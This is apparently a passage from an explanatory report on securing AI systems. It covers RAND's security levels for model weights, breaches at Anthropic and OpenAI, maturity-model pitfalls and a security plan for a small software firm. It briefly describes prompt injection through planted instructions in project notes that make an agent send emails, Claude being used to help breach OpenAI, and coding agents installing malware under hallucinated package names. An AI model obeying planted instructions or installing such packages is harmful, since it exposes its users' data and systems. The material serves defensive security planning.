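The intrusion shows how a company with strong software of its own can still let attackers in through a supplier. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, a supplier's security should match the organisation's own, and the security of these business tools evidently did not. Cathedral's agents never reached the weights, so the intrusion doesn't show that someone could have stolen them. But internal messages can help with a later attack, for example by revealing who works with the weights. The thieves in the Binance case began by learning what particular engineers did.

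Anthropic deserves some credit for its monitoring. The company says it flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

OpenAI had a similar experience in September. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke in with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They said they had reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026).

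### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI reported it to the FBI, which arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October. Prosecutors charged the engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

According to the criminal complaint summarised in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras recorded the engineer about six times in September near the conference room, which the engineer had no authority to use. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI then added one, which the FBI says filmed the engineer entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up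 meeting rooms and calendars, and left a second recorder in an unattended bag.

No court has tested these allegations, and the defence asked the public to withhold judgement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials say the device was meant to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, but the complaint does not explain what the engineer would have done with the recordings. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

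Nobody has reported a theft of weights in either October case, and a recorder couldn't have captured them. Most of the safeguards in the example of the two-terabyte file wouldn't stop a recorder, which can capture research ideas. RAND's separate levels for know-how are useful for this reason. The SL3 benchmark for weights includes regular sweeps for unauthorised devices where a company stores its weights. A developer that wants to protect its ideas would need to sweep its meeting rooms too.

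The case also shows why background checks at hiring are not enough. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate inside the company, and the first two can work on an employee who was honest when hired. A company therefore has to watch for unusual behaviour throughout a person's employment, such as repeated visits to rooms they have no reason to enter. However, employees who feel constantly suspected may leave or stop reporting their own mistakes.

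### Why nobody can confirm the highest levels

An attacker-based level describes the result security is meant to achieve, which is stopping attackers. Most process maturity grades don't, as critics of maturity scores have long objected. A claim to have reached an attacker-based level is also easier to disprove. If a small criminal group steals the weights of a developer that claims SL3, outsiders have good reason to reject the claim.

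Proving the claim right is much harder. A realistic test of SL5 would cost up to a billion dollars and need perhaps a thousand specialists, who would have to bribe or threaten employees, tamper with suppliers' equipment and intercept communications. Most of this would be illegal, and some of it would be dangerous. A successful test attack could also expose the weights.

Testers can safely try parts of such an attack. For example, a company could give a tester an engineer's account and ask them to smuggle out a two-terabyte dummy file. RAND's SL3 benchmark already calls for an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and tests for insider threats. This makes claims up to SL3 reasonably testable. At SL4 and SL5, a company can show that individual defences work, but not that they would all hold against an attacker who combines methods nobody has seen before.

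The definitions also require only that a system can "likely" stop the matching attacker, so some attacks may still succeed. As with prompt injection, the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts. A developer that several states want to steal from therefore needs a better chance of stopping each operation than one that attracts a single attacker.

The lists of safeguards have the same weakness as the maturity models, because both depend on expert opinion. A developer could implement every SL3 measure and still be vulnerable to a criminal group through a route the experts missed. RAND anticipated this, describing its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warning that fixed requirements can distract an organisation from its own needs.

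AI is also changing what attackers can do. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may now rival some of the most sophisticated attackers. Hacktron's three researchers reached a leading developer's internal code with help from a model that anyone can rent. If a $10,000 attack can now achieve what used to cost $1 million, a system built for SL2 may no longer stop the attackers in that class, even if its defences haven't changed. An attacker-based grade therefore needs an expiry date, and assessors should repeat their tests with the best AI tools available to those attackers.

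### Where process evidence still matters

A security level describes a system at one moment, but people change jobs, suppliers update their software and staff ask for exceptions. If the engineer moves to another team in March and keeps access to the weights interface until June, the design is still SL3, but for three months one more person could steal the weights than the company realises. A regular access review would catch this, and an assessor could use its records to see whether such gaps usually last days or months.

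Process evidence is most useful for assessing suppliers and insiders, the two weaknesses involved in the October events. A single attack test covers a few suppliers on a few days, so to judge the rest, an assessor needs a list of the outside applications connected to the company's systems, with each one's permissions and last review date. For insiders, the assessor can check how quickly the company removes access when people leave and what happened after past alerts. Rehearsed incident procedures also matter, because a hardware limit that gives a company 46 days does little good if nobody investigates the alarm.

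RAND's benchmarks include many such processes, including staff training, supplier reviews and an insider threat programme. The two approaches therefore work best together. An organisation can use the attacker-based level as its goal, attack tests to check whether its defences meet the part of that goal that can be tested safely, and process records to judge whether they are likely to keep meeting it.

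### What an ordinary company can use

Few companies hold weights that a foreign state would try to steal. The retailer rents its main model and downloaded its search model from a public site. RAND sees no point in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download, but the retailer still has to prevent tampering with its copy.

The retailer can likewise decide which attacker each asset should withstand. Refunds might need to withstand a fraudster with a few weeks and £10,000. Customer records might need to withstand a criminal group or a disgruntled employee, but defending them against a foreign intelligence agency would be unrealistic. These decisions make it easier to plan a test. The retailer could hire testers for two weeks, give one of them an ordinary employee's laptop and account, and ask them to take 1,000 invented customer records from a copy of the system. The head of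 customer service would learn more from the result than from a move from maturity level 2 to level 3.

The same question helps the retailer assess the supplier of its rented model. If the supplier claims SL3, the retailer can ask which systems the claim covers, whether it includes the supplier's own employees and outside software, and who tested it and when. The retailer should especially check the systems that hold its customers' emails, since a level for model weights does not cover them.

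## Common mistakes when adopting the guidance

Once the retailer has decided which attackers to plan for, it has to put the guidance into practice, and organisations make several common mistakes at this stage. The best evidence of these mistakes comes from public auditors, who can inspect government bodies' records. Much of the rest comes from vendors who sell products or services to fix them.

### Scoring before anyone knows what is running

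Organisations may fill in a maturity questionnaire before they have found all their AI systems, because the questionnaire can take ten minutes while the search may take months. A company that knows of eight agents, six of them with owners, may report that 75% of its agents have owners. If a search then finds 12 more without owners, the true figure is 30%.

Even organisations required to keep an inventory of their AI systems leave some out. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, found that the list omitted several AI tools that the IRS had obtained under contract to help build criminal cases. Over a quarter of the entries did not explain how the agency would benefit. GAO recommended that the IRS search its existing contracts for AI and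 tell staff clearly that contracted and sensitive law enforcement tools belong on the list. In an earlier audit, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. Two inventories included systems that were not AI.

Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) claims that a full count of AI components is three times larger than a count of models alone. This is weak evidence of hidden AI, because Snyk sells the tool that produced the data and because a count that includes more kinds of component will normally be larger.

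Cycode, which sells security software for AI-assisted programming, recommends that organisations spend a month finding AI tools, a month measuring what they do and a month enforcing rules before scoring anything. The Cloud Security Alliance puts its 30-minute self-assessment near the start. Either order can work if organisations use an early result only as a rough guide to where to look and don't report it as a score.

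Another mistake is waiting for a complete inventory of agents before acting. According to Cycode, OWASP expects organisations to need several quarters to classify all their agents for its grid. A team can remove an agent's unnecessary permissions on the day it finds the agent.

### Answering from memory before a board meeting

Cycode describes teams completing maturity models from memory before board meetings, but gives no figures on how often this happens. Boards often want a score by a set date, and the manager who fills in the questionnaire may not run the controls it covers. Cycode also cites a survey, without naming its sponsor, in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI and 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. At least 49% therefore reported both, though some may have found the shadow AI because their visibility was good.

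The British government's experience is more convincing, although it concerns ordinary cyber security. The government relied on departments to assess themselves until April 2023, when it launched GovAssure, under which outside reviewers check the security of critical systems. The reviews of 58 systems in 2024 found significant gaps. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) lists asset management, monitoring and response planning among the basic controls at low levels of maturity. Computer Weekly's *UK government under-prepared for catastrophic cyber attack, hears PAC* quotes Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, as telling MPs that "we were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment". His remark doesn't show how far departments had overrated themselves. Departments still assess themselves first, but accredited reviewers then verify the assessment,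 according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025).

A company that can't afford outside reviewers can use a simpler rule from Cycode. For each claim, it writes down what would prove the claim and who could produce that proof within one working day. To claim that it enforces its AI policy, for example, it would need a log of what its software blocked last month. If it has no such proof, it leaves the answer blank, so the security team can see a gap that a guess might hide. This rule is stricter than the SANS evidence cap, which still allows a score of 2. Most of Cycode's own examples of proof are reports that its product generates, but a dated spreadsheet or an export of current settings can serve just as well.

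### Making the top level the target

Board members may well read 3 out of 5 as a mediocre mark. The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations against aiming for level 5 in most categories, but Cycode says this advice has usually been dropped by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee. The plan then becomes "a budget request with no ceiling". Cycode gives no data for this, but it seems plausible when the scale ends at "optimizing".

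Aiming for level 5 in every category can use up money that would reduce losses more in a weaker category. Suppose raising security monitoring from level 4 to 5 would cost £80,000 a year and avoid £10,000 of expected losses, while raising data security from level 1 to 2 would cost £20,000 and avoid £50,000. A company that compares costs with avoided losses would pay only for the data security improvement.

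The Cloud Security Alliance notes that some level 4 capabilities depend on other categories reaching level 3 first, which affects the order of the work. Each target should come with a reason as well as a date, so that the board can question the target itself and not just approve or refuse the budget. For example, "level 3 for identity, because our agent can change customers' records" includes a reason, while "level 5 by 2028" includes only a date.

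### Reassessing once a year

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes ten causes of failure when public bodies adopt AI. One is "speed asymmetry", where an employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes but the organisation needs months or years to write rules for it. When Britain's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools, many were already using them to draft policy and letters.

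An annual assessment can miss new uses of AI and new threats. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 571 reported uses of AI at 11 US agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. A complete inventory from 2023, if never updated, would have covered at most 51% of the uses reported in 2024, though better reporting may explain some of the increase. Known threats also change quickly. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's 2025 report on agents listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites recorded software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category of risk.

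The Cloud Security Alliance suggests reassessing every year, which Cycode considers too slow. Cycode also suggests separating the score from the evidence behind it, which mostly resolves the disagreement. An organisation can calculate the score once a year and update the inventory, permissions and logs continuously. Scoring every month would mainly take time away from repairs.

### Treating one catalogue as complete

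A team that has worked through a well-known list can easily believe that it has covered everything. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tested how much such lists cover when several agents share tools, memory or tasks. They compared 16 security frameworks with 193 threats, and gave each framework a score for each threat:

- **1:** minimal guidance
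- **2:** moderate, indirect guidance
- **3:** a direct and specific remedy

For example, an attacker might steal an access token that one agent sends to another. General advice to protect credentials would probably earn a 2, and instructions for keeping tokens out of agents' messages a 3. The researchers counted a threat as covered if the score was at least 2. These four frameworks covered the most threats:

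| Framework | Threats covered at least indirectly | Threats with a specific remedy |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for agents | 126 (65.3%) | 28 (14.5%) |
| US defence department's toolkit for generative AI | 120 (62.2%) | 9 (4.7%) |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model and set of defences for agents | 120 (62.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 (9.8%) |

Most of OWASP's coverage was indirect, and its list offered little or nothing on 67 threats. Combining frameworks helps because they have different strengths. MITRE ATLAS did best on attacks that exploit trust between agents, and the defence department's toolkit did best on data leaks. Of the 193 threats, only five scored 1 (little or no guidance) in every framework, and the other 188 had at least indirect guidance in one or more.

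The 65.3% is a rough measure of the OWASP list's coverage, not the share of attacks the list would stop. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which a specialist in agents then reviewed. They looked for threats that single agents don't face, so the results have little bearing on the retailer's assistant. Each of the 193 threats also counts equally, however unlikely or harmless it is. Nguyen and colleagues also write in their summary that no framework covers most of any category of threats. That can't be right under the definition above, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all threats must cover more than half of at least one category.

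Salahuddin and colleagues made a similar comparison for public bodies, checking five general frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, against their ten causes of failure. They rated each framework's coverage of each cause as full, partial or none. They rated all five "none" for shadow AI and for alert fatigue, in which analysts miss real attacks among too many false alarms.

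These ratings are judgements based on reading the documents, and some seem strict. For example, ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard, has controls on asset inventories and acceptable use, so it seems to deserve a "partial" rating for shadow AI. The causes come from earlier literature, and the researchers collected no field data to test them.

An organisation can still use one catalogue as its base, as long as it adds the threats it finds by examining its own systems. It can also test the catalogue against a recent incident, such as the Binance theft, by checking whether any entry would have led to a relevant control.

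### Writing a ban that drives use out of sight

One common mistake is to ban AI tools outright. A ban is quick to write, but it may not remove the risk because staff can work around it. In the SANS Institute's self-assessment, an organisation with a yes-or-no policy that people commonly work around scores 2 out of 5. To score 3, it has to provide approved tools, account for the sensitivity of its data, and treat agents differently from chatbots.

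There is little evidence that banning AI tools leads employees to use them secretly. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools, but UpGuard, a security vendor, ran the survey, and the figure doesn't show whether bans made any difference. Comparing similar companies with and without bans would be more useful. Still, employees who break a ban have an obvious reason not to report a leak of confidential data. Infosecurity Magazine quotes John Sotiropoulos of OWASP as saying, "I think people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability."

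The retailer could approve one chatbot for public and internal information, forbid staff to enter customers' data into any other tool, and promise to answer requests for new tools within three working days. A narrow ban like this is easier to follow because staff have an alternative. According to Cycode, OWASP's grid only allows an organisation to eliminate shadow AI, not govern it in place. The retailer can eliminate shadow AI by reviewing and approving a tool as well as by blocking it.

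### Buying a product instead of naming an owner

Salahuddin and colleagues call another cause of failure the "governance vacuum". IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a defined job, but none of them is responsible for employees' use of AI tools, so nobody is accountable after an incident. Buying a product can be easier than deciding who is responsible, because whoever takes on the role needs authority that another department may have to give up.

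The IRS audit gives a partial example. GAO found that several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI but none managed AI investments across the agency. GAO was mainly concerned with whether the investments served the agency's goals, not whether attackers could exploit them. The audit also shows why an owner needs a deputy, since one IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time.

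One mistake is to buy security products before giving anyone the authority to act on what they find. A discovery tool may find an unknown agent with access to customers' records, but somebody has to decide whether to switch it off and then deal with the department that relies on it. If nobody has that authority, the alert stays open. A filter leaves the same gap and also misses some attacks. The SANS Institute gives only 2 out of 5 to an organisation whose AI security owner lacks formal authority. It makes sense to name the owner first, list the decisions that person will have to make, and then buy a product only if it helps to make or enforce them.

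### Too much guidance

Some of the people who publish the guidance agree that there is too much of it. While introducing another framework in June 2026, Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's project on generative AI, told practitioners that "there is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again", Infosecurity Magazine reports. His project has added to the amount of guidance. An OWASP presentation on NIST's website lists six parallel initiatives, including threat intelligence, red teaming and agent security. In the SANS Institute's announcement of its own framework, a maturity model, Cochran describes security leaders who had read the global standards and "still did not know what to do on Monday morning".

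The main argument for a short first list is that people can finish it. A team with 40 free days a year that starts 30 projects may complete none of them, while five finished controls give protection straight away. For a company that uses agents, a reasonable first list would be:

- an inventory of AI systems
- a named owner for each one
- the fewest permissions each can work with
- logs that can explain what it did
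- a tested way to switch it off

Organisations that start with a short list of security measures may never go beyond it. A short list also leaves out measures that some organisations need from the start, such as theft protection for a developer with valuable model weights. Setting a review date and keeping a written record of postponed measures makes them harder to forget.

### A plan for a 200-person software firm

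A small firm may copy a large bank's programme because it hired someone who used to run one, or because a consultant brought a template from a larger client. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a 200-person software firm with two AI integrations needs a different programme from a global financial company with a dozen agent platforms. This is expert judgement rather than a measured result, but a worked example shows how large the difference can be.

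Suppose the smaller firm sells project-planning software to other businesses. Both its AI features use a rented model. One summarises a customer's project notes and can do nothing else. The other is an agent that moves deadlines and emails the people affected. The firm's developers also use coding agents. Its two security employees can together spend 100 days a year on AI.

The planning agent needs the most attention because anyone who can edit a project note could plant an instruction that makes it send emails. The summariser can mislead a reader, but it can't take any action.

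Cycode argues that companies that write software face more danger from coding agents than from the AI systems they deploy. That argument suits Cycode's business, but the company also cites research presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, in which about 20% of the software packages that models recommended did not exist. An attacker can register a commonly invented name and publish malware under it, which a coding agent may then install. Newer models may invent fewer names. Companies can largely avoid the problem by letting their build systems install only approved packages.

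| Period | What the firm does | Evidence it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Lists its AI features, coding agents and other AI tools; names an owner for each, with power to switch it off; stops the planning agent from emailing anyone outside the customer's project; publishes a one-page policy with approved tools | The inventory, the old and new permissions, and the policy |
| First quarter | Gives the planning agent its own identity; checks each change against the rights of the user who asked for it; logs every action; restricts package installation; plants test instructions in project notes; rehearses a shutdown; then scores itself for the first time | Logs, test results and the time the shutdown took |
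| First year | Hires outside testers for a week, repairs what they find and retests; reviews the model supplier's contract; rehearses a data leak; scores itself again | The testers' report, the retest results and both scores |

The firm could aim for level 3 on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale within a year in governance, identity and access management, application security, data security, AI-supported development and incident response. Level 2 is enough in the other six categories. Level 3 in governance should be fairly easy to reach, because one short policy can cover a firm of this size.

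These targets fit the alliance's advice for small organisations. On the separate SANS scale, Cochran would recommend at least stage 3.

The alliance sets one to three objectives per category at each level from 2 upwards, so the firm's targets include 18 to 54 objectives. At an average of two days each, they would take 36 to 108 days, which roughly fits the 100 available. Reaching level 5 in every category would take 96 to 288 days, and probably more, because higher levels tend to need more work.

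The firm should also record what it has decided to leave undone, and what would change its mind:

| Left undone | When to reconsider |
|---|---|
| An AI governance committee | The owners can no longer settle decisions in a short monthly meeting |
| An in-house red team | The agent changes too often for outside testers and automated attacks to keep up |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An important customer requires one |
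| A detailed financial model of AI risk | The planning agent can spend money, or an insurer asks for figures |
| Custom AI models for detecting attacks | The existing security products miss attacks that such a model could catch |

A global bank would need much of what this firm leaves out. With 2,000 agents that each changed once a month, it would have to check about 96 changes every working day. Software would have to do the routine checks, and a permanent team would handle the exceptions. Level 4 would be a reasonable target in the foundational and structural categories, and the bank might justify level 5 in a few where it faces the greatest losses. A committee would also make sense, because a change to one agent could affect departments in several countries.

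At the same rate, the software firm's two features would change only 24 times a year, and each feature's owner could check changes the same day. If the firm copied a bank's monthly approval committee, a developer might wait four weeks to correct one sentence in the agent's instructions, and would soon find a way to avoid asking for approval.
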